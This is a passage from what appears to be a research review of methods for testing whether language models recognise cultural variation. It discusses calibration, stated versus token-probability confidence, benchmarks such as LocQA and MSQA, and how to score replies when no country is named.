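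Two features of the study probably make the models look more overconfident than they would be with ordinary users. First, the prompt cast the model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, although it also warned against overstating that knowledge. Second, while building the benchmark, the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a Doubao model, and flagged those the models usually got right for possible revision or replacement. This lowers accuracy, especially for later models from the same three families, which raises calibration error. Even so, if a model is right less than half the time at 90% confidence, its confidence doesn't usefully warn users that an answer may be wrong.

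A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer 38.8% of the time, far more than any other model, and had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 21.7%. When it did give a definite answer, it was right more often than Claude Opus 4.6 (64.5% against 58.5%), although its overall accuracy was much lower (39.5% against 48.1%).

### Why overconfidence is a different fault

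Every MSQA question concerns one culture and has one right answer. A model can correctly report that mourning customs differ around the world and still give a wrong answer about Thailand's customs with complete certainty. Saha and colleagues note that variational awareness is distinct from calibration.

On the driving question, a model can do well on the entropy drop and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model divides its points 65 to 35 when no country is named, then gives "right" 95 for Kenya. It is wrong about Kenya and badly overconfident, but it does well on the entropy drop because its entropy has fallen by 0.65 bits. A more cautious wrong answer would have scored worse, because it would have left more entropy. Now suppose another model always gives each side 50 points and is right half the time. It has a perfect calibration error of zero, but its entropy drop is also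 zero.

Calibration matters more for the other part of meta-cultural competence, in which a system tells users where its knowledge of their culture is lacking and asks them questions. If a model reports 95% confidence in nearly everything, its confidence scores don't show when a question is needed.

### Estimating norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested what models report about variation between societies. They asked for an estimate for each society separately and calculated the differences themselves, rather than asking the models how much societies differ. Each of the 150 situations paired one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, arguing or kissing, with one of ten settings. The researchers asked each model what average rating people from a named society would give each combination, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each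 model answered five times for every society and situation, and the researchers compared the averages with survey results.

For each situation, two figures compare a model's estimates with the survey. The first is the spread of the estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey. The second is the correlation between the estimates and the survey, which shows whether the model correctly identifies where people are stricter and where they are more relaxed.

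| Model | Spread, as a share of the survey's | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 |

Random error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, the spreads were 47% to 54% of the survey's. The correlations were .26 to .40 after also correcting for inconsistency in the models' answers. The models' answers matched the survey well on which behaviours are more acceptable than others within a society, with correlations of .83 to .87, but much less well on how societies differ. They matched those differences best for kissing and flirting and worst for ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar.

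The researchers explored the GPT-5 results first. In April 2026, before querying the other three models, they preregistered (published in advance) their predictions that the estimated differences would again be too small and that the models would again do better on behaviour that people call vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

They also disclose departures from their registered plan. The models were meant to run without reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned on every call even at its lowest setting. They later found that a software fault had dropped most of the GPT-5 ratings, and correcting it lowered GPT-5's spread from 58% to 49%. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the spreads are too small, but the table is a weak basis for ranking the models because their reasoning settings differed.

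The human data are also limited, because the samples weren't nationally representative and, on average, 70% of respondents were students. Asking GPT-5 about university students barely improved its match with the student respondents, so the high share of students probably isn't the main cause of the gap between GPT-5's answers and the human data.

When the prompt named no society, the models gave ratings close to their ratings for the United States, although those from Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly closer to its ratings for Australia. In all four models, these default ratings were closer to the ratings for the United States than to the model's average across all 90 societies. This is the most relevant result for variational awareness because it shows how the models answered when no culture was specified. The use of an English prompt may have contributed, since Canada, New Zealand and the United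 Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

### What small differences between societies can mean

A model that has learned that norms vary, but not which societies are stricter, should give similar estimates for all of them. Similarly, somebody asked to guess the heights of 90 strangers would guess near the average each time, even knowing that heights differ. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the estimates equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the true values. GPT-5's correlation was .27, so its estimates should have had about 27% of the survey's spread, but they had 49%.

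The other three models also spread their estimates more widely than their accuracy justified. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over many situations, but the gaps are large. The narrow spreads may therefore reflect only a lack of cultural knowledge about which society has which norm, so they don't show that the models treat cultures as alike.

Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that asking the models poorly may also explain part of the result, and they tried several other ways of asking. When they reworded the question or used a scale from 0 to 100, the spreads were still well below the survey's in all four models.

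Asking in local languages made more difference. In a test with 16 societies and 30 situations, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, from 41% of the survey's spread to 82%, but its correlation rose only from .24 to .29. The differences it described were much larger, but only slightly better matched to where the survey found them. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a stricter check because respondents in both received the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

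An evaluator could ask more directly how far apart the strictest and most relaxed societies are on kissing in a restaurant, without asking which societies they are. A model could answer this well with no information about Algeria, so the question would help to distinguish a model that lacks information about particular societies from one that lacks information about how much societies vary.

### Whether stated reports match token probabilities

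Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ran an early test of whether models can report their own probabilities. They gave each model a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are". They also quoted the fragment and asked which word was likely to come next. The results differed, and agreement generally weakened as the question moved further from simply continuing the text. Reading the probabilities usually gave better results. They concluded that a poor answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The six models they tested were small or old even then, because OpenAI's chat models didn't return token probabilities.

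Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. Both methods judged grammar accurately but agreed with each other only weakly (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. This would suggest that the model has special access to its own probabilities, but they found no such advantage.

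Training may help a little. *Looking Inward* (2024) argued that models can learn to introspect by practising predictions of their own behaviour. But it also reported that the models failed at this for some properties of longer answers, and predicted whether a hint would sway them no better than other models did.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence was close to the average from its token probabilities. But across individual questions, the rank correlation between the two was weak or negative in most cases. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that one measure can replace the other.

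Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where stated confidence comes from inside the open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state just after the answer explained 38%. Copying that state from one question to another could raise or lower the confidence the model reported. The model had formed this assessment before anyone asked for it, and blocking its later access to the question and answer made little difference.

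A model's stated confidence reflects something about its internal state, but it doesn't directly report token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise describes stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities as two partly independent and incomplete expressions of a richer internal state.

A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it would give an answer to a user more than whether the answer is right. In the study of reported confidence, Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In models that weren't reasoning, token probabilities distinguished right answers from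 wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

Comparing stated confidence between providers may thus partly measure how readily each model commits to an answer, a tendency that developers can change. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that extra calibration training improved several kinds of confidence score, including those based on token probabilities and on agreement between repeated answers. If one provider has done such training and another hasn't, their models' calibration errors on cultural questions will differ even when the models know the same amount about culture.

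The token probabilities used as the standard in these comparisons also depend on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open-weight models on four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before the answer when reading its probability. After the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of .57, well below the .70 of stated confidence. After the prompt that originally produced the answer, they scored .76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated. Anyone who reports that stated reports fail to match token probabilities therefore needs to specify the prompt used for both.

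### The case for stated reports

A model's stated reports can describe the world more accurately than its token probabilities, even though the two match poorly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first showed this with a biased coin. They told a model how often the coin should come up heads and asked it to simulate one flip. Its token probabilities were far from the odds it had been given. It came much closer when asked to write out the distribution or a sequence of 30 flips.

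They then had models estimate how groups of people had answered survey questions on politics, global issues and books. They scored the estimates by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make two distributions equal.

| Source of the estimate | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, distribution written out | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
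| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were worse than assuming that every option was equally popular, mostly because they were too concentrated. Adjusting them with a temperature setting reduced the distance to 0.273. Chat training causes this concentration but can leave the written distribution intact. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) chose written distributions over token probabilities because of these results.

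The same figures rule out using a model's written distributions to estimate its token probabilities, or the reverse. If GPT-4's written distributions were 0.229 from the survey on average and its token probabilities were 0.550 from it, the two must have been at least 0.321 apart on average. Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers that follow it. On the driving question, a model with this gap would correctly report a split of two-thirds to one-third and still answer "right" almost every time.

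The case for asking a model how sure it is may be stronger for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer misses most of their uncertainty. Kumaran could compare the two measures in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence was better at telling right answers from wrong ones in four. Asking may also work better with larger models. In the grammar tests by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers read their probabilities, but larger ones did better when asked. The leading closed models are large, and most are reasoning models.

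A good written distribution is therefore evidence that a model has information about cultural variation, particularly for customs that no encyclopedia tabulates. A bad one is weaker evidence that the model lacks this information, for the reason Hu and Levy gave. Neither shows whether the model uses such information when it answers ordinary questions, so an evaluator also has to examine those answers.

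### Wording the questions

The prompt should specify what the shares refer to. "How common is it to drive on the left?" could be about countries, people or roads, and a model that interprets it differently from the evaluator will look wrong. The list of answers should include "other" and should be the same whether or not the prompt names a country.

The test should include control questions whose answers don't vary across cultures, such as what a red traffic light means. If a model reports wide variation on these too, its answers only reflect the suggestion in the question. The controls should be worded exactly like the rest of the test.

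An evaluator should ask for the answer and the confidence in separate conversations, quoting the answer in the second, because asking for a probability in the same prompt can change the answer. The evaluator should also be careful about which answers to quote. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and it also depended on how they wrote the correct one.

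Rounding can distort entropy when a model reports its own probabilities. A reported split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while a split of 99 to 1 has 0.08. The difference of 0.21 bits is as large as many of the effects an evaluator would look for, and it may come only from rounding to the nearest five. Asking for whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 may help, as may averaging over several calls and wordings.

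Where an interface returns token probabilities, the evaluator can measure stated confidence more precisely by including the probabilities of digits the model could have written instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* does this for the first digit after "0." and counts each digit as the middle of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95. If the written reply shows only a 9, but the model gave 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

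## Scoring how the model answers when no culture is named

To see whether a model considers cultural variation in its ordinary answers, an evaluator can ask questions whose answers depend on culture, without naming a culture, and sort the replies by how the model handles the omission. The test needs only written answers, so it works on any closed model.

### Choosing test and control questions

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, contains a usable rule for choosing test questions. An answer depends on region if people in several places could ask the same question but need different answers because their local rules differ. Questions about speed limits, voting rules and school grades qualify. A question about the capital of Kenya doesn't, because it concerns one place and has one answer.

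Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, compiled 44 questions that don't name a country for a test set called LocQA. Examples include questions about the emergency phone number, the shape of a stop sign and the first workday of the week. The writing guidelines ruled out phrases like "your country" because they would treat the model as a person who lives somewhere. Real users also leave out the country. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots, including "When was the first child labor law passed?" When they tested three models, defaulting to the United States was among the four most common failures.

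The test also needs control questions that closely resemble the test questions. "How many hours are there in a day?" is a good control for "How many working hours are there in a week?", but a sum like 2 + 2 is too different to reveal a habit of hedging about customs. A second set of controls repeats the test questions but names a country. If the user mentions Kenya and the model still asks which country they mean, it isn't reacting to missing information.

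### Sorting the replies

The examples below answer the question "What is the emergency phone number?"

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumes one culture | "Call 911." |
| Mentions variation | "It is 911 in the United States and Mexico, and 112 in Spain." |
| Asks the user | "Which country are you in?" |
| Declines | "I can't help with that." |

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, used a similar scheme for 2,520 replies about law and public services. They labelled whether each reply relied on one country, named several without choosing, stated only general principles, or refused or went off topic. They had no label for replies that ask the user to clarify. The general-principles label covers replies such as "most countries have a short emergency number", which neither answer the question nor warn the user. In the four-way scheme, these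 fit best with the replies that decline.

Many replies fit more than one category. "It's 911, but where are you?" both assumes a country and asks for the user's location. A workable rule is to ask whether a user in Nairobi who read the whole reply would realise that the answer may not apply to them. If so, the reply counts as mentioning variation or asking, even if it starts with the American number. "In the United States, it's 911" also passes because it states its scope, as Wang and Suresh recommend when the location is missing. The evaluator should still record which country the reply used, because a model that always starts with the United States has a default, even if it discloses that default.

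The four kinds don't cover accuracy, so the evaluator has to mark facts separately.

### A worked score

Suppose an evaluator puts 100 test questions and 100 control questions to three invented models, once each.

| Model | Questions | Plain answer | Mentions variation | Asks | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Test | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blunt | Control | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging | Test | 6 | 84 | 6 | 4 |
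| Hedging | Control | 9 | 83 | 5 | 3 |
| Selective | Test | 60 | 25 | 12 | 3 |
| Selective | Control | 96 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The score is the share of test replies that mention cultural variation or ask which culture is meant, minus the same share for the controls. On the test questions alone, the hedging model would score highest at 90%, against 37% for the selective model and 3% for the blunt one. After the controls are subtracted, the selective model scores 33 points, with a standard error of about 5, while the blunt model scores 3 and the hedging model 2.

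A model gets no credit here for declining to answer, because it can decline for reasons unrelated to culture. The evaluator should separately report the share of test questions and the share of control questions that the model declines. If a model declines 40% of the test questions and none of the controls, something about the test questions is causing it to decline.

Asking which country the user means is useful only if the model then uses the answer. An evaluator can therefore reply "Kenya" each time the model asks, and check whether its next message contains the right answer or another question.

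### What models do when the country is missing

Models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, and typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. They were worse at recognising clear questions as clear, so part of this apparent skill was a tendency to call everything ambiguous. Control questions expose the same fault in written answers.

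These models are no newer than GPT-4.1, and much of the ambiguity concerned names or dates rather than places. Still, because a model can recognise ambiguity without acting on it, a low behavioural score is weak evidence that the model lacks awareness.

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 prompts that named no country and tested them in English and Chinese on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With no system prompt, the English replies often stayed general or compared countries. When instructed in the system prompt to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of Chinese replies. The prompts were short phrases such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", which encourage encyclopedia-style answers. A user who asks how long they have to appeal against a dismissal might get a more specific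 and more misleading answer.

LocQA uses full questions in 12 languages and counts how often models give the American answer to questions in the 11 languages other than English. Across 32 models it appeared in 50% of replies, although it was correct for only 26% of the local cases. Grok 4 had the largest excess and Falcon 3 had almost none.

However, the largest part of this excess came from replies that gave the right local answer and added the American one. One reply to a Korean question about the international phone code said the code depended on the user's location, then listed those for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. LocQA counts the American code as an intrusion, while the four-way scheme counts the reply as mentioning variation. Both are defensible, because the list is useful to a Korean speaker in Los Angeles but also shows which foreign country the model lists first.

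A model can also get a low LocQA bias score because it gives few concrete answers. The automated judge found no concrete answer in 18.2% of replies overall, and the rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave fewer concrete answers had lower bias scores. Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores without the replies that lacked a concrete answer, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

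Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked seven models questions about names and cities. Each question offered two options, one American and one from a country associated with another test language. For example, the model had to say whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". The researchers asked in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Without that sentence, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Most of the other six models gave a valid answer more than 99% of the time.

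They suggest that GPT-4o had safeguards against cultural bias, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that nobody can say which name is common "here" without knowing where "here" is, and when the only options are two names, the model can point this out only by declining to choose. GPT-4o declined somewhat less in the other languages, which fits this explanation because the language narrows down the place. Unlike the four-way scheme, the published rates don't separate bare refusals from replies that explain what is missing. The rates are also for a 2024 model, so they can't replace a test of GPT-6.

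### Separating the default from adaptation

A good test measures both a model's default answers and its ability to adapt them to a culture. Veselovsky and colleagues compared answers to English questions that stated the user's country with answers to questions in the local language that didn't. For most models, stating the country raised the share of locally appropriate answers by more than 10 percentage points. The increase was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The models had the local information but often didn't use it when the country wasn't stated. However, stating the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

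*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 questions about food, family or leisure, each with four equally valid options from different cultures. The model first chooses with no context, then with the user's location, and then with the location and an instruction to choose something locally appropriate. Signal lift is the share of choices that match the user's location minus the share that matched it with no context. Prior stickiness is the share that still don't match after the instruction.

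With no context, the United Kingdom and the United States together received about 35% of the choices across six models, twice the 17% they would have received if choices were spread evenly. DeepSeek V3.2 had the most concentrated default but tied for best at adapting, with 66% of its choices matching the user's location after the instruction. Gemma 3n had the least concentrated default and reached only 56%. Ranking the models by their defaults would therefore have misled readers about how well they serve users who say where they are.

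The name "prior stickiness" implies that a model misses the right answer because it sticks to its default. But a model that has no information about what people in Ethiopia eat can't identify the Ethiopian option, even if it readily drops its default. The test by Arora and colleagues also forces a choice among four options, so it can't give credit for a clarifying question.

Users often reveal their background indirectly. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests how models handle this, using 4,992 conversations about pictures of things like thermometers and rooms, covering ten countries. Each has six versions, ranging from no clue about the user's country to an explicit statement of it. In one version, the user mentions the French retailer Fnac, so the model should give the temperature in Celsius. After a single clue, models named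 the right country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap. The only closed model in the study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

For expressions with no correct answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening, Miao and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differ between countries. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs with different answers. If a model answers "evening" for seven countries and "afternoon" for three, 21 pairs differ and the score is 0.47. Divergence generally grew as clues accumulated, though for some models it fell when the user stated the country. Like the entropy drop, this score doesn't depend on correct answers. It also includes any divergence caused by changed wording alone, so an evaluator should measure the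 divergence from swapping one French retailer for another and subtract it.

The same study shows that a model's default answers need not all match one country. With no clues, models that guessed the user's country most often chose the United States, and Gemini gave every price in dollars. But they mostly gave measurements in metric units. A test with only one type of question could have found an American default or none, depending on the type.

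*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers suit a user whose cultural norms are only implied in conversation. It uses 60 invented users from six cultures, each of whom follows some of their culture's health norms and avoids others. For instance, a user might defer to elders on medical decisions. The model reads 18 earlier conversations in which the user never names their culture, then answers 52 health questions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's answers suited the user.

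| What GPT-5.2 received | Norms the user follows | Norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The norms stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 scored eight times higher for users who avoid their culture's norms than for users who follow them. Almost all of this gap comes from how the model answers when it knows nothing about the user, as Varadarajan and colleagues also argue. An answer that ignores the norms already suits someone who avoids them. Subtracting the scores without the conversations (the first row) leaves an improvement of 3.0 points for norms the user follows and 4.4 points for those they avoid. GPT-5.2 helped to write the conversations, wrote the marking checklists and graded the answers, including its own, so the exact scores are less reliable than this comparison.

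A test scenario that names no culture can still reflect a particular one. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) scored models for political bias on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 on scenarios that named no culture and averaged 2.7 on those set in 12 specific countries. The scenarios with no named culture dealt with the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while some of the country-specific ones dealt with religion or colonial history.

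### Awareness scored from dishes and songs

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, use "cultural awareness" differently. They give a model each prompt 500 times, asking for a short text about, for example, a person having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picks out the dishes, and software matches them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that often records an item's origin. The prompt may name a country, hint at one through a personal name such as Juan, or do neither.

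Four numbers summarise the result. Granularity measures how precisely an item is named, so it is higher for "Kung Pao chicken" than for "stir-fry" or "vegetable". Diversity is the number of different items, specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt, and consensus is how much the items overlap across prompt languages. The study covered seven models, 13 languages and six topics, including music and clothing. For a given model and prompt language, average granularity stayed about the same whichever country the prompt named.

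None of these four numbers measures whether a model recognises that an answer varies by culture. A model writing a story about one dinner has to choose a dish, and it has no reason to ask a question or mention other cultures. It could score well on all four by recalling many national dishes. MAKIEval can reveal which countries a model defaults to when the prompt names none. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) measured this default in another way and found that 60% of Gemma-2-9B's replies to such prompts aligned most closely with the United States or the United Kingdom. MAKIEval works on closed models and needs no answer key, but it depends on what Wikidata covers and treats pizza as Italian wherever people eat it.

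### Disclaimers, hidden instructions and prompt language

Some models attach a line like "customs vary by region" to anything about food or family. Control questions catch this only if they cover the same topics, so "What do people eat for breakfast?" should be paired with a question such as "Which meal comes first in the day?" Stricter scoring also helps. Wang and Suresh counted a reply as covering several countries or regions only if it named at least two. An evaluator can similarly give credit only when a reply offers two concrete answers or asks which country the user means. If a model's score drops sharply under the stricter rule, most of it came from stock phrases.

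Providers can also add instructions that callers never see. Wang and Suresh note that leaving out the system prompt removed only their own instructions, so their results describe deployed products rather than the underlying models. An evaluator can't remove hidden instructions but can measure how much visible ones change the score, by running the test with no system prompt, with a neutral one and with one that demands a single answer. If the score varies widely across these runs, a hidden instruction could have changed it by as much.

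Hidden instructions may also include the user's location. Adding "Which country am I in?" to the questions is a simple check. A model that answers correctly has received the location from somewhere, so if it gives 999 or 112 as the emergency number, it is adapting to that location rather than giving its default answer. Sending the same questions from two countries is a stronger check.

The prompt's language is a clue to where the user lives. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, so it is reasonable for a model to assume Japan. Spanish is much less informative. LocQA covers 20 Spanish-speaking places, and models favoured those with more speakers, such as Mexico, over those with fewer, such as Honduras. The test should therefore run in at least two languages that many countries share, with a separate score for each language.

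Answers can also be worse overall in some languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put 20 advice questions with no cultural content to models in six languages, and an automated judge rated every model's English answers best. Each language therefore needs its own controls, so that evaluators don't mistake a general drop in quality for a change in cultural behaviour.

### Judges with cultural gaps

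An automated judge can sort replies into four kinds fairly easily. In LocQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified which answers each reply gave, and people agreed with it on 92% of 80 judgements. With so few judgements, the true rate could be from about 84% to 96%.

Deciding whether a reply suits a culture is much harder. *JuICE* (2026) had native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot replies. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop rather than the roadside tea stall local readers would expect. No automated judge found more than 48% of the errors the speakers had marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, scoring 0.51 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

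Automated judges do better with a detailed marking guide. *CURE* (2025) gave an automated judge and trained annotators the same guide for 400 replies, and they agreed well on whether answers were correct (a kappa of 0.79). They disagreed mostly over conflicts between norms or distinctions between subgroups.

The size of the error also differs between cultures. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared automated scores for AI-made stories with scores from five African communities. For the Luo, the scores from all five automated judges correlated strongly with the community's (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

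Sometimes there is no single standard for a judge to match. Ayad and colleagues asked 60 people in 12 countries whether short texts showed faults such as stereotyping. The majority answers matched across all 12 countries on only one of the 11 underlying questions. On four others, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. These majorities are shaky because each country had only five people, but a judge that applied one universal standard would probably be wrong for some people. *Jury Duty* (2026) makes the related point that a judge's undeclared cultural assumptions affect the score.

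These errors can create false differences between languages even in the four-way test. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the replies that mention variation or ask, and wrongly credits 5% of the rest. The selective model's true score of 33 points is then multiplied by 0.90 − 0.05, which gives 28. If the same judge recognises only 70% of such replies in Bengali, with the same 5% wrongly credited, the score there is 21, although the model behaves identically in both languages.

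As with grouping replies by meaning, a speaker of each language can check the judge by sorting a sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels or the model's name. People can often sort all the replies in a test of this size. Wang and Suresh had one bilingual annotator label all 2,520 replies and a second relabel 150 of them, because they were concerned that an automated judge would introduce the same defaults they wanted to measure.

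## Checking a substitute against real token probabilities

An evaluator can use sampling, stated reports or sorted replies on any closed model, but can't see how far the results differ from the model's token probabilities. On an open-weight model, the evaluator can also compute the entropy drop from the logits and compare it with the substitute's result. Few researchers have checked a substitute against token probabilities. Ye and colleagues checked sampling on one model, and Jian and colleagues checked it on four small ones, but neither study compared entropy drops.

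### A study an evaluator could run

1. Choose at least eight open-weight models from at least four families (a family is one developer's models of one generation). Include some reasoning models and several models of about the same size.
2. Write at least 100 questions with short lists of possible answers. Give each question a version that names no country and a version that names one, and vary the country between questions.
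3. Compute Δ for every question from the logits, after checking the option mass and averaging over both option orders.
4. Compute Δ again from 50 sampled answers to each prompt, and again from the shares the model states when asked. Also record how often its ordinary replies mention variation or ask for the country.
5. Repeat step 4. A substitute that gives different results on two runs can't match the logits on both.
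6. Compare each substitute with the logits question by question within each model, then compare how they rank the models.

The sampling takes 10,000 calls per model each time, for 200 prompts with 50 samples each.

For each question, the evaluator subtracts the logit-based Δ from the substitute's Δ. The average difference is the substitute's bias, and the standard deviation shows how much its error varies from question to question. The correlation between the two Δs across questions shows whether large drops in one tend to match large drops in the other. The evaluator can also count how often the two have the same sign, using only questions where the logit-based Δ is at least 0.3 bits from zero. With 50 samples, the standard error for one question is about 0.15 bits, so a drop smaller than 0.3 bits can easily get the wrong sign by chance. Sorted replies aren't measured in bits, so only the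 correlation and the ranking make sense for them.

Counting error limits how well even a perfect sampling procedure can match the logits. In Saha and colleagues' Llama results, Δ had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 bits across questions. With that much variation, counting error alone would limit the correlation to about 0.96 with 50 samples per prompt and 0.83 with ten. A correlation of 0.7 with 50 samples would therefore point to another fault, such as a hidden temperature setting or first tokens that don't match the written answers. Using more questions makes the correlation estimate more precise. An observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.96 with 25 questions, and 0.85 to 0.93 with 100.

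The agreement required depends on what the evaluator wants to report. For a claim about a single custom, such as which side people drive on, I would not accept a substitute that gets the sign wrong on more than 5% of the questions with large drops. For a comparison between models, the size of the bias matters less than how much it varies from model to model, because a bias that is the same in every model cancels out. If a substitute's bias is −0.12 bits in one open model and −0.02 in another, it can create a gap of 0.10 bits between two models with the same Δ, so a gap of that size between two closed models would not show that they differ.

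Each substitute needs its own check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for travel destinations in two ways. When the model named one destination per call at a temperature of 0.2, it gave the same one every time, so the entropy was zero. When it wrote out a distribution in one call, it listed 34 or 35 destinations, with an entropy of about 4 bits. At most one of these results can be close to the model's token probabilities, so a good result for sampling is no reason to trust stated shares.

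### When rankings agree and questions don't

The numbers in this table are invented. They give Δ in bits for three models on four questions.

| Model and method | Driving side | Wedding dress | Staple food | Date format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, logits | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Model 1, substitute | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Model 2, logits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
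| Model 2, substitute | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model 3, logits | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Model 3, substitute | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The substitute ranks the models perfectly and gets their averages right. But on single questions, its scores run nearly opposite to those from the logits, with a correlation of −0.98 for model 1. An evaluator relying on it would report that model 1 reflects variation in staple foods and date formats but not in driving or wedding dresses, when the logits show the opposite.

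Real data are unlikely to be this neat, but model size can easily produce the same pattern. Larger models do better on most tests, so two measures that both improve with size will rank models of different sizes similarly, even if they have little else in common. The study therefore needs several models of about the same size. It also needs more than a few models, since a substitute unrelated to the logits would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six.

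Averages hid a failure of this kind in a study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of estimating whether an agent had succeeded. One used the probability that a different, open-weight model gave to the agent's final action. On software tasks, its average confidence was 69%, close to the actual success rate of 73%, and its calibration error was low, at 10 points. But its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because it gave nearly every attempt a similar score.

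Equal AUROCs can mislead in the same way. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) computed entropy from sampled answers and from logits on six models, and found that both predicted errors on the MMLU exam about equally well. It concludes that sampling can replace logits. That is reasonable for predicting errors, but the two measures could have equal AUROCs even if one missed errors in history and the other missed errors in law.

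### Recognising a name and writing it

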